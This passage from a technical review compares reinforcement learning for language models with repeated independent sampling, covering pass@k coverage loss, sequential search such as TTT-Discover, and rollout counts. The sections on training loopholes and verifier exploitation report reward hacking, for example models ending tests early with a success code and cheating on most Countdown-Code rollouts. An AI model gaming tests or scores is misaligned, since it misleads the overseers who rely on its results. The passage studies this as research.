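|---|---|---|
| Success rate on algebra problems | 18% | 20% |
| Success rate on geometry problems | 2% | 0.02% |
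| Pass@1 over all problems | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Pass@256 over all problems | 99.9% | 81% |

The average score rises, while almost all the geometry problems drop out of reach. Best-of-n on the base model would have kept finding them.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's, which suggests that lost variety is only part of the problem. In the example, a higher temperature would mostly vary the wording of the algebra.

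A KL penalty didn't protect coverage either. With a small penalty for moving away from the original model, pass@1 was about the same as without one, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the original model, which has wider coverage, and the experiment doesn't explain it.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that the entropy of individual tokens can be a misleading guide to how varied a model's answers are. They drew 32 answers per question from ProRL, an Nvidia model with an unusually long training run. Training had raised its token entropy from the base model's 0.44 to 0.52, but had lowered the entropy of its final answers from 1.30 to 0.66. That drop is equivalent to going from an even choice among 3.7 answers to an even choice among 1.9.

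They also followed one model of 1.5 billion parameters through 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared which of 675 olympiad problems it and the base model could solve within 256 attempts. At step 30, 13 problems were solved only by the trained model and 22 only by the base model. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61, and pass@256 had dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. On the harder 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, coverage rose by one problem, from 70.0% to 73.3%, at some intermediate steps and ended at 66.7%.

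Training can even make a model fail at problems that the base model solves easily. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on problems that it already solved 30% to 60% of the time. Ten attempts at such a problem would almost always include a success. After training, the success rates on a noticeable share of these problems were close to zero. The paper attributes this to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem harms another because all the problems share the same weights. At the same total number of rollouts, success rates were more even across problems when the model made 128 attempts per problem in each round than when it made 8.

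*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way correct answers can become rarer. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so when an update reinforces the answers in a mostly successful batch, it takes probability from answers that didn't appear in it, including correct ones. An answer with probability $p$ is absent from $N$ rollouts with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 1%, that is 85% with 16 rollouts and 0.6% with 512.

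All these losses make best-of-n an overestimate of what the trained model can reach, because independent sampling leaves the base distribution unchanged.

### Longer training and more rollouts per problem

ProRL argues that the pattern Yue and colleagues found is confined to domains such as mathematics, where the base model is already well trained, and that longer training on a wider range of tasks does extend what a model can solve. ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and uses GRPO with several additions to preserve variety. One periodically resets the reference policy for the KL penalty so that the policy can move further.

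Wu and colleagues, who include some of ProRL's developers, checked this claim question by question. They sampled the trained and base models equally often, up to 16,384 times per question on some tasks, and did the same for several other pairs of models.

| Trained model | Solved only by the trained model | Solved only by the base model | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5B) | 48 | 175 | 2,388 |
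| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 83 | 104 | 761 |

Chance alone would produce gains and losses in about equal numbers. If a model solves a question once in $n$ attempts on average, $n$ attempts include a success only about 63% of the time, so even two identical models would often differ on it. A split of 48 to 175 is far more uneven than chance would likely produce, but 16 to 23 and 83 to 104 are not, so the evidence for a net loss is weak for the last two models in the table.

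ProRL's gains depended heavily on the task. Only 9 of its 48 new questions were mathematical. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it answered 96% correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against the base model's 40%. On three other tasks, the first version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tried. Longer training reached some new solutions, as ProRL's developers had claimed, but lost more than three times as many.

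BroRL took a ProRL model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps and trained it further with 512 rollouts, or attempts, per problem instead of 16. After 191 more steps and about 20 million rollouts, its average mathematics score had risen from 61.7 to 63.0. With 16 rollouts per problem, the score peaked at 62.1 and then fell slightly. Part of the advantage came from more efficient training, because with 512 rollouts fewer problems had only successes or only failures. This raised the share of samples useful for training from 41% to 62%.

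With equal training time, the 512-rollout model's pass@1 was only 0.33 percentage points higher over more than 10,000 problem instances. On some benchmarks, neither method gave consistent improvement, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the hardest problems. A higher pass@1 isn't evidence against the objection of Yue and colleagues, who never disputed that training makes a single answer more likely to be correct.

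### Rewarding coverage

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate, so it has no reason to value a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts over one it already solves half the time. The reweighted method of Tajwar and colleagues, which they call MaxRL, maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate instead. For a problem with success rate $p$,

$$\ln p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

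The probability that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so raising the logarithm lowers this probability for every $k$ at once. Plain policy-gradient training keeps only the first term, pass@1. With $N$ rollouts per problem, the method can include terms up to about $k=N$.

GRPO and MaxRL weight easy and hard problems differently. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives changes in the success rate a weight of about 10 whether the model solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time. With 16 rollouts, MaxRL gives a weight of about 15 at 1% and about 1 at 99%. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved problems contributes to the loss of coverage, but they leave that question to later work.

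In the MaxRL experiments, two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on about 50,000 maths problems. Each run scored about 4.1 million rollouts, from 1,000 rounds of 256 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. On the four test benchmarks, GRPO lost coverage at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found. MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both the base model's and GRPO's in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark. When a perfect checker was available, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

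In a smaller experiment, a 360-million-parameter model was trained for up to 50 passes through GSM8K. GRPO and a simpler method reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes and lost a great deal of coverage as training continued. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the run.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, and much of the loss seems to come from the objective that standard methods maximize. It is less clear whether MaxRL finds new solutions. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 1%, its pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%, but 3,000 attempts with the base model would also have about a 95% chance of solving it.

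### Problems the base model never solved

To look for new solutions, researchers select problems that the base model has failed every time. Cheng and colleagues collected problems that their base model hadn't solved in 128 attempts and trained models with different numbers of rollouts per problem. With enough computation, more rollouts raised the chance that at least one of four answers was correct. They found the same on a broader set of hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in 16 attempts. On easier problems, more rollouts mainly made the model's answers more consistent.

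The study covered three base models and both easy and hard problems, and used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours in total. But its coverage results on hard problems only compare trained models with one another, at four attempts each. Cheng and colleagues don't use them to show that a trained model would beat the base model at hundreds of attempts. Training only on problems the base model had never solved also caused the model to forget easier ones. Mixing in some easy problems largely prevented this.

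A base model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate were 1%, it would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in $k$ attempts rule out success rates above about $3/k$ with 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and about one in 2,700 for 8,192. Since almost any text has some tiny probability under a language model, "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond some stated number of samples. For example, a solution with a base probability of one in a million would count as new at 1,024 samples but not at 10 million.

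*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training to separate gains from losses. Some problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When the experimenters restricted updates to problems with no successes in 8 rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes could cause progressively larger declines. These results suggest that a falling pass@256 is poor evidence that the model has learned nothing new, since losses on easy problems can hide the gains.

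Standard GRPO would learn nothing from problems where every rollout failed. The update in this experiment presumably works by making the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

Training has a clearer way to extend what a model can solve when problems need long chains of reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain shrinks exponentially with its length. If a base model gets each step right half the time, it will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. It will solve a three-step problem one time in eight, which gives training plenty of successes to learn from. If training on short problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a few thousand of its samples would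 be very unlikely to include a full solution.

The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. Yue and colleagues would call the change an improvement in existing skills, while their critics would say the model can now solve problems it couldn't before. The second description is more useful for estimating tail reach, because it reflects how rare the complete solution was.

A poor base model can prevent this kind of progress. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses tasks in which a model must choose the right sub-task at each step. In one simple case, training succeeds if the base model chooses the right sub-task often enough at the start. Otherwise, the model settles on a poor procedure, because a wrong method sometimes produces a correct answer and training then reinforces that method.

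A model can learn solutions that its base model lacks from an outside source. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts k. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same data by imitation and by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, with one attempt, the reinforcement-learning model scored 40.8% and the imitation model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond its base if the training problems follow a planned sequence, called a curriculum.

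By late 2026 the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy comes from solutions that the base model would find within a few thousand attempts. Standard training makes models lose the ability to solve more problems than they learn to solve, but the size of the loss depends on the objective, the number of rollouts and the mix of problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a way to preserve the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and finds that most of the method's advantage comes from keeping those problems solvable. The paper still holds that new solutions require something more, such as imitation, a curriculum, search or tools.

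How far training can go remains open. The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are short problems with a single correct answer. Sampling a base model thousands of times also can't distinguish a solution with a probability of one in 100,000 from one with a probability of one in $10^{20}$, though their equivalent numbers of draws are very different.

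### Loopholes that appear during training

The question of whether training goes beyond repeated sampling applies to exploiting flaws in a score as well as to finding correct solutions. If a trained model exploits a loophole, the base model may already have used it occasionally, or earlier training may have made it likely enough to appear in samples.

The best-known early case is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI researchers simulated in 2019, in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Hiders scored points by staying out of the seekers' sight, and both teams learned from scratch by reinforcement learning. After about 25 million episodes, hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and by about 110 million, hiders were locking the ramps in place. After about 380 million, seekers found a flaw in the simulator, which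 let an agent move a box it was holding even while standing on it. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter.

The untrained agents moved roughly at random, so they would almost never have carried out such a sequence. It would also have earned them little reward, because seekers need to ride boxes only when the hiders have built shelters and locked the ramps elsewhere. Independent draws from the untrained agents would have met only untrained hiders. The formula $nq$ assumes a fixed fraction of high-scoring freak solutions, but here each team's progress changed which strategies scored well for the other.

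Language models, by contrast, may start out knowing about a loophole from their training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks with known loopholes, taken from the company's production training. One loophole was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. The model learned to exploit the loopholes after the researchers had told it about them, either in synthetic documents or in its instructions. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that training increases a model's use of a loophole it already knows about, but little evidence about how long an uninformed model would take to find one.

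*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks the share of rollouts that exploit a loophole at each training step. Its task is a programming version of the Countdown number puzzle, in which a model can earn the proxy score without solving the puzzle. The paper uses a second, true score only to detect cheating. Of eight ordinary models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

Cheating was far more common in models that had first trained on another model's example solutions, some of which involved cheating. These models cheated in almost none of their rollouts when reinforcement learning began, but learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps. The cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% in two of them, and it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. The larger the share of cheating examples, the earlier the rate rose sharply and the higher it went. Some models started cheating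 when their true score stopped improving, and others switched from correct solutions to cheating.

A behaviour that takes over within 100 training steps probably wasn't extremely rare at the start. If each step scored 512 rollouts, 100 steps would score 51,200. To appear early enough to spread, the loophole would need an initial probability of at least about one in 50,000, unless other learning had made it more likely. Best-of-n with the same number of rollouts would probably have found it too, but it would have returned one cheating answer, whereas training produced a model that cheats almost every time.

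How often a model cheats before training isn't enough to predict when cheating will take over. *SimHack* (2026) defines this onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. Some models that cheated more at the start reached this point much later than models that had hardly cheated. For the same starting model, the timing also changed markedly with the order of the training problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

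If the odds of cheating grow exponentially during training, a model that starts out cheating less often can plausibly overtake one that starts out cheating more. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of its rollouts and its odds of cheating double every 20 steps, while another cheats in 0.1% and its odds double every 10. The first reaches 50% after about 133 steps and the second after about 100, because making up a tenfold difference in the starting rate takes only about 3.3 extra doublings.

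## Sequential search against independent sampling at equal budgets

A numeric score, such as a program's speed, shows how far a search got, while a pass-or-fail score shows only whether it found a solution. Four studies from 2026 compare sequential search with independent sampling on numerically scored tasks, where language models write programs and a verifier scores them automatically. The results range from a more than fourfold advantage for sequential search to an apparent win for independent sampling.

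### Training a model on one problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage. Its method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model, here OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while it works on a single problem, and only the best solution it ever finds counts. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, a verifier scores them, and one gradient step updates the weights. Most attempts start from earlier solutions, which is called state reuse. The system stores these solutions, picks eight at the start of each round and has the model try to improve each of them 64 times.

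The comparison for the training run is the best of 25,600 independent draws from the same model, the same number of attempts. The two don't use exactly the same amount of computation, because only the training run also updates weights.

One task is to write a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics processor. The calculation, TriMul, is part of the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and human programmers had already competed to speed it up. On Nvidia's H100 processor, TTT-Discover's best kernel took 1,161 microseconds. The best kernel from 25,600 independent draws took 5,390 microseconds, and the fastest human entry took 1,371.

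The gap was much smaller on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between a number in one set and a number in the other occurs in as few pairs as possible, relative to $n$. TTT-Discover gave an upper bound of 0.380876, and independent sampling gave 0.380906.

| Problem | Better | Best human result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
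|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel, H100 (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel, A100 (microseconds) | Lower | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Fishing-net programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from gene data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

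The autocorrelation row shows how sequential search builds up its advantage. The problem is to find how low the peak can be when a nonnegative function is convolved with itself. In TTT-Discover's run, programs based on gradient descent first lowered the bound to about 1.510. Programs based on linear programming then lowered it to about 1.504, and the last gains came from concentrating on the constraints closest to binding. Independent sampling got no lower than 1.51004, about where the gradient-descent stage had ended. To go lower, a single sample would have had to make the improvements of several stages.

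On Erdős' problem, independent sampling improved on the best human result by about 40% as much as TTT-Discover did. It also beat the 0.380924 reached by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system in which frozen language models rewrite the best programs found so far. One reason is probably that there was little room left for improvement, since mathematicians have proved that the true value is above 0.379005, only half a percent below the human record.

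Another reason is that each independent attempt contains a sequential search. The model writes a program that searches for an answer for up to ten minutes, and TTT-Discover's winning program combined gradient descent, hill climbing and simulated annealing. Best-of-n therefore selected from the results of thousands of optimizers, each already far better than a random guess.

### State reuse

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing some of them on the H100 kernel task while keeping the number of attempts the same. They timed these kernels themselves, so the figures differ slightly from the leaderboard's.

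| Model weights | Starting point of each attempt | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to favour the best attempts | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| The same, with a cruder rule for choosing solutions | Earlier solutions | 1,329 |
| Trained on the average score | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| Frozen | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Trained to favour the best attempts | From scratch | 5,274 |
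| Trained on the average score (plain reinforcement learning) | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Frozen (best-of-n) | From scratch | 5,352 |

State reuse made the largest difference. With frozen weights, it cut the best runtime by a factor of 2.6. Training without reuse improved the runtime by at most 1.5%, but adding training to reuse cut it by a further factor of 1.7.

The winning kernels suggest why. They merge the many small operations around the main multiplication so the processor moves less data, and they store numbers at lower precision so an optimized library can do the multiplication quickly. Each change shortens the runtime on its own, so a search that starts from earlier kernels can add them one at a time, while a model starting from scratch has to get them all right in one attempt of limited length. Training can't make up for this quickly, because the model produced only slow kernels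 to reinforce when it started from scratch.

But fifty gradient steps is a short run, and some of the models in the pass@k comparisons trained for thousands. The experiment doesn't show that training without reuse would have stayed at 5,300 microseconds in a longer run. The paper also gives a single best runtime for each configuration, so a difference as small as the one between 1,986 and 2,061 may be due to chance.

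The experiment gives only a lower bound on the equivalent number of independent draws. None of the 25,600 draws came close to 1,203 microseconds, so the chance of a single draw reaching that time is probably below one in 8,500.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested a minimal form of state reuse. Hill Sampling freezes the model and carries forward only the best program so far and its score. In each round the model proposes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as high. This is close to the re-centring search on a normal score. The baseline, repeated sampling, edits the original program every time.

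The study covered three mathematical problems, each with a different open model of 20 to 32 billion parameters, and ran each method three times. On each problem, every method had the same number of model outputs, from about 5,000 on Erdős' problem to about 38,000 on a problem about sets of integers. Hill Sampling was the strongest method on Erdős' problem and on circle packing, which asks for 26 circles in a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. On the set problem, no method was significantly better than another.

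The margin on Erdős' problem was modest because repeated sampling also had a high average best score. With gpt-oss-20b, Hill Sampling reached 0.380882, about 80% of the way from best-of-25,600 to TTT-Discover, using a frozen model a sixth of the size. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different starting programs and time limits.

On Erdős' problem, Beck and colleagues found that more elaborate forms of reuse had no significant advantage over editing the single best program. They tried keeping several top programs, adding programs unlike the best ones, and evolving 64 separate populations before merging them.

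### Mean against maximum

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score, but how far a search reaches into the tail depends on its best attempt. Training can raise the average and still lower the best score. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of 512 attempts averages about 3.0. If training raises the mean to 1 but halves the standard deviation, the best of 512 falls to about 2.5.

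Beck and colleagues saw this divergence when they trained models with evolution strategies. In each round they scored 32 random perturbations of the weights and their 32 opposites. Training raised the mean score on circle packing, but the maximum was highest with a learning rate of zero, when the perturbed models learned nothing. Repeated sampling from the unperturbed model reached an even higher maximum.

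They tried several fixes. Crediting each perturbed model with the best of eight attempts matched the objective to the goal but didn't beat repeated sampling. Raising the temperature whenever entropy fell prevented entropy collapse but didn't improve the best score. Adding evolution strategies to Hill Sampling gave no improvement either. Gan and Isola's evolution strategy did beat random perturbations in most of their comparisons, but they measured average accuracy over many questions.

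TTT-Discover uses an objective that lies between the mean and the maximum. Up to a constant factor, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the score. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is the average score, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximum. For a normal score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\mu+\beta\sigma^2/2$, so the objective rewards spread as well as a high mean. In the example above, it prefers the original, wider distribution once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.7.

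No single value of $\beta$ worked well throughout training. A large value made training unstable early on, and a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust $\beta$ for each group of attempts so that the reweighted group is $\ln 2$ nats from the unweighted one, the same distance that would result from keeping only the better half of the group.

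Most of training's gain on the kernel task depended on the choice of objective. Training on the average score improved on frozen weights with reuse by only 4%. The new objective with a fixed $\beta$ reduced the runtime to 1,484 microseconds, and adjusting $\beta$ reduced it to 1,203. Part of the problem with the average is that the score is one divided by the runtime, so going from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds might take a breakthrough but raises the score by only about 5%.

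Beck and colleagues also tried a similar weighting in their evolution strategies, without success. The two studies used different tasks, models and training methods, so it remains uncertain how often training adds anything to state reuse.

### Where independent sampling keeps up

Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve have many parts, including archives, separate populations and rules for choosing parents. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked whether those parts improve the results. They gave each of three methods 20 dollars of model use per problem on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's collection. Two of the methods were ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system that generated 500 to 800 programs per problem, and independent sampling, which generated up to 2,000.

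In the third method, sequential conditioned sampling, the language model writes 20 programs per generation. From the second generation on, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from the earlier ones that ran successfully, along with their scores. The method restarts from scratch after ten generations. The procedure doesn't select for high scores, although the scores in the prompt show the language model which of the three programs did best.

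Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on 2 of the 9 problems and tied it on 2, while conditioned sampling beat it on 4 and tied it on 2. Conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling on 4 problems, worse on 2, and the same on 3. Seeing earlier programs therefore seems to help somewhat, but much less than state reuse helped on the kernel task.

The methods tied because they all reached the best solution that the formulation permits, so their equal scores don't measure how far each could have gone. On the uncertainty inequality problem, for example, a solution is a short list of coefficients, and every method found the same bound, 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed more coefficients and rescaled the problem to avoid numerical errors, all three methods found 0.3482.

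Even when there is a lot of room to improve a score, sequential search doesn't always have an advantage. Another of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. With 20 dollars, ShinkaEvolve found 402, and both simple methods found 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often construct an answer directly instead of extending known arrangements, which leaves them far from the record.

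The set problem, which asks for a set of integers with many different differences but few different sums, shows how a sequential search can get stuck. Hill Sampling's best run reached a score of 1.1095 in its second round and never improved on it. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the starting program, which searches only integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and may contain integers in the millions. After they switched to another model, removed the starting program and told the model that good sets are sparse, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. In the 20-dollar comparison, ShinkaEvolve had also stopped at 1.1095, whereas independent sampling reached 1.1237, the highest score of the three methods. Editing a program that searches small integers mostly produces similar programs, so independent draws may have been more likely to try something else.

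The results also depend on the type of task. On ten machine-learning competitions, where programs usually fail at first and need debugging, independent sampling matched a specialized system called AIDE on only two, and conditioned sampling did so on six. On ten programming contests with a budget of 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential structure may lead it to pursue poor approaches, with little time to correct them on such a small budget.

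All these counts are uncertain. The mathematical comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and ShinkaEvolve's results vary between runs. On circle packing, it found its best packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt like the one used for the comparison. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw similar variation in *Let the Barbarians In*, where they ran three evolutionary systems three times on each of ten problems from computer systems research. On the cost of moving data between clouds, one system averaged 927 with a spread of 171, and another averaged 955. A single run of each could easily have reversed their order.

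### Sixty-four draws against a few training steps

The apparent win for independent sampling comes from *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026), which again uses gpt-oss-120b to write GPU kernels. The main comparison gave each method 320 attempts across five tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. Best-of-n drew 64 independent kernels per task. The alternative trained the model on all five tasks together for one to five steps and kept the best checkpoint. According to Barnes, best-of-64 succeeded on all five tasks, and on 18 of 20 in a wider test, while training achieved 30.6%, less than a single draw from the model before this training.

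These percentages measure different things. Best-of-64 succeeds on a task if at least one of 64 kernels is correct and faster than the reference, whereas the 30.6% is the share of all the trained model's kernels that are both. In the one training run that Barnes reports task by task, the first 32 attempts per task, made before any training, already included a fast and correct kernel for every task, so that run also scored 100% by the best-of-n standard.

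Measured by share of successful kernels, best-of-n scored 39.8% and the training method scored 30.6%. Training can't have caused this gap either, because the method keeps the best checkpoint, including the untrained one, so its score can't be lower than the untrained model's score in the same run. The two sets of runs must have differed in some other way. On a second group of five tasks, best-of-n had a share of 36.9%, while the training method had 17.5% before its first training step and 16.3% after it.

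Barnes argues that training makes the model more confident in its worst kernels. The evidence is a negative correlation between a kernel's speed and its improbability under the model, and this correlation grew stronger during training. As printed, the correlation supports the opposite conclusion, because a negative value means that the model tends to assign higher probability to faster kernels.

The set-up would have favoured independent sampling in any case. A kernel only had to be faster than the reference, and 16 draws almost always produced one that was, so a better search had almost no room to improve the result. Training used plain GRPO, which maximizes the average, and did not reuse states. Barnes attributes the contrast with TTT-Discover to sparse rewards in the latter, but TTT-Discover works only with continuous scores, and its tasks included kernels. It also made 80 times as many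 attempts. When the target is low and the budget is a few hundred attempts, it is sensible to sample independently and stop at the first success, but the experiment can't show which method would reach further into the tail.

### Programs that exploit the verifier

A search optimizes whatever its verifier measures. Cheng and colleagues conclude from ten systems tasks that generated solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators", and recommend robust verification and varied test cases. Many of their runs used OpenEvolve, an open re-implementation of AlphaEvolve.

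Beck and colleagues also built on OpenEvolve, and found programs exploiting its verifier on the set problem. They tightened the checks so that a set must consist of distinct whole numbers, none large enough to risk an integer overflow, which could give a wrong count. The verifier's code appears at the bottom of every program the model edits, so the model can read it while writing.

Small tolerances matter when records differ by tiny amounts. Verifiers for circle packing often allow overlaps of about $10^{-10}$ so that rounding errors don't invalidate a good packing. Hill Sampling's record exceeds the previous published one by less than $10^{-8}$, so Beck and colleagues checked it with no tolerance. Two rival records that had appeared online failed the same check. After the circles were shrunk to remove the overlaps, one rival scored below Hill Sampling's record and the other slightly above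 it.

Their verifier for Erdős' problem is looser. It recomputes the bound a program reports and accepts a discrepancy of up to 0.0001, about four times Hill Sampling's improvement over AlphaEvolve. If a search ranked programs by the reported bound, misreporting it could improve a program's rank more than finding a better solution would.

Large gains need checking too. One kernel that Barnes selected ran 860 times faster than the reference. The speedup might be a real improvement on an inefficient reference, or it might come from a flaw in the timing or correctness test.

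Other programs follow the rules, but their scores become less reliable measures of what the benchmark is meant to test. The competition organizers who reviewed TTT-Discover's TriMul kernels confirmed that storing numbers at lower precision was allowed, but warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. On the gene data, TTT-Discover added steps that directly optimize the benchmark's metric. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a better score doesn't guarantee that the results are more biologically valid.

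A search can exploit noise in a score without finding a clever program. Gideoni and colleagues also had several methods design "scaffolds", procedures that call a language model repeatedly to answer competition maths questions. Each search scored its scaffolds on 30 questions, three times each. Their noise estimates imply that such a score has a standard deviation of roughly two percentage points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it is. The chosen scaffolds lost more than ten points on a new set of questions, while a simple majority vote, which no search had selected, lost about five.

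A sequential search can magnify such errors. In Hill Sampling, a program that gets an unbeatable score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring becomes the starting point for every later edit. In best-of-n, such a program is one candidate among thousands, and once someone notices it, the runner-up is still an independent, legitimate attempt. Hill Sampling also magnifies lucky scores, though less, because it never re-evaluates its best program and keeps the highest score it has recorded.

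## How many rollouts frontier training evaluates

None of the comparisons at equal budgets gave a method more than about 38,000 attempts at a problem. Developers of general-purpose models score millions of rollouts in a single training run, and the largest companies could probably score billions. If those rollouts were independent draws from the base model, their number alone would determine how extreme a score to expect. Some developers publish enough detail for us to count the rollouts, but for closed models we have to infer the number from an estimate of computing power.

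### Counting from open reports

The number of rollouts in a run is the number of weight updates times the questions per update times the attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives all three for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, so it scored 5.32 million rollouts, which agrees with Thinking Machines' count. The model activates 37 billion parameters per token. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that.

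In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates and Meta's larger Llama-4 Scout for 7,100. Their standard update used 48 maths problems with 16 attempts each, which would make about 5.7 million rollouts for the smaller model. They also tested batches 2.5 times as large. If the smaller model's run used those, the total was about 14 million rollouts.

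The number of rollouts varies more among runs that train agents, whose rollouts involve many actions. *ToolAnchor* (2026) trains a language model to use tools over as many as 100 turns, and its settings allow for 3,000 rounds of 512 rollouts, or about 1.5 million in total. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a model to plan a robot's actions, reports a result after 2,304 rollouts.

| Run | Model and rollout length | Updates or rounds × rollouts in each | Rollouts |
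|---|---|---|---|
| BroRL (2025) | 1.5 billion parameters | 191 further steps, 512 rollouts per problem | about 20 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, smaller model | 8 billion parameters, usually up to 16,384 tokens with the prompt | 7,400 × 768 | 5.7 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | 17 billion active parameters | 7,100 × 768 | 5.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 37 billion active parameters, up to 65,536 tokens | 10,400 × 512 | 5.3 million |
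| MaxRL (2026) | 1.7 or 4 billion parameters | 1,000 × 4,096 | 4.1 million |
| *ToolAnchor* | Up to 100 turns, responses up to 10,000 tokens | 3,000 × 512 | up to 1.5 million |
| TTT-Discover (2026) | gpt-oss-120b, one problem per run | 50 × 512 | 25,600 |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | Robot tasks | 6 × 384 | 2,304 |

Model size doesn't reliably predict how many rollouts a training run scores. BroRL scored nearly four times as many as R1-Zero, with a model about 1/25 the size.

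Training runs on long tasks use fewer rollouts. *SCALECUA* (2026) trains a model to operate a computer, with up to 50 turns per rollout. Each round of 256 rollouts takes about 11 minutes on 64 GPUs, so training evaluates about 33,000 rollouts a day. At that rate, matching R1-Zero's total would take more than five months. DeepSeek reached that total in 198 hours with eight times as many GPUs.

### Estimating closed runs from computing power

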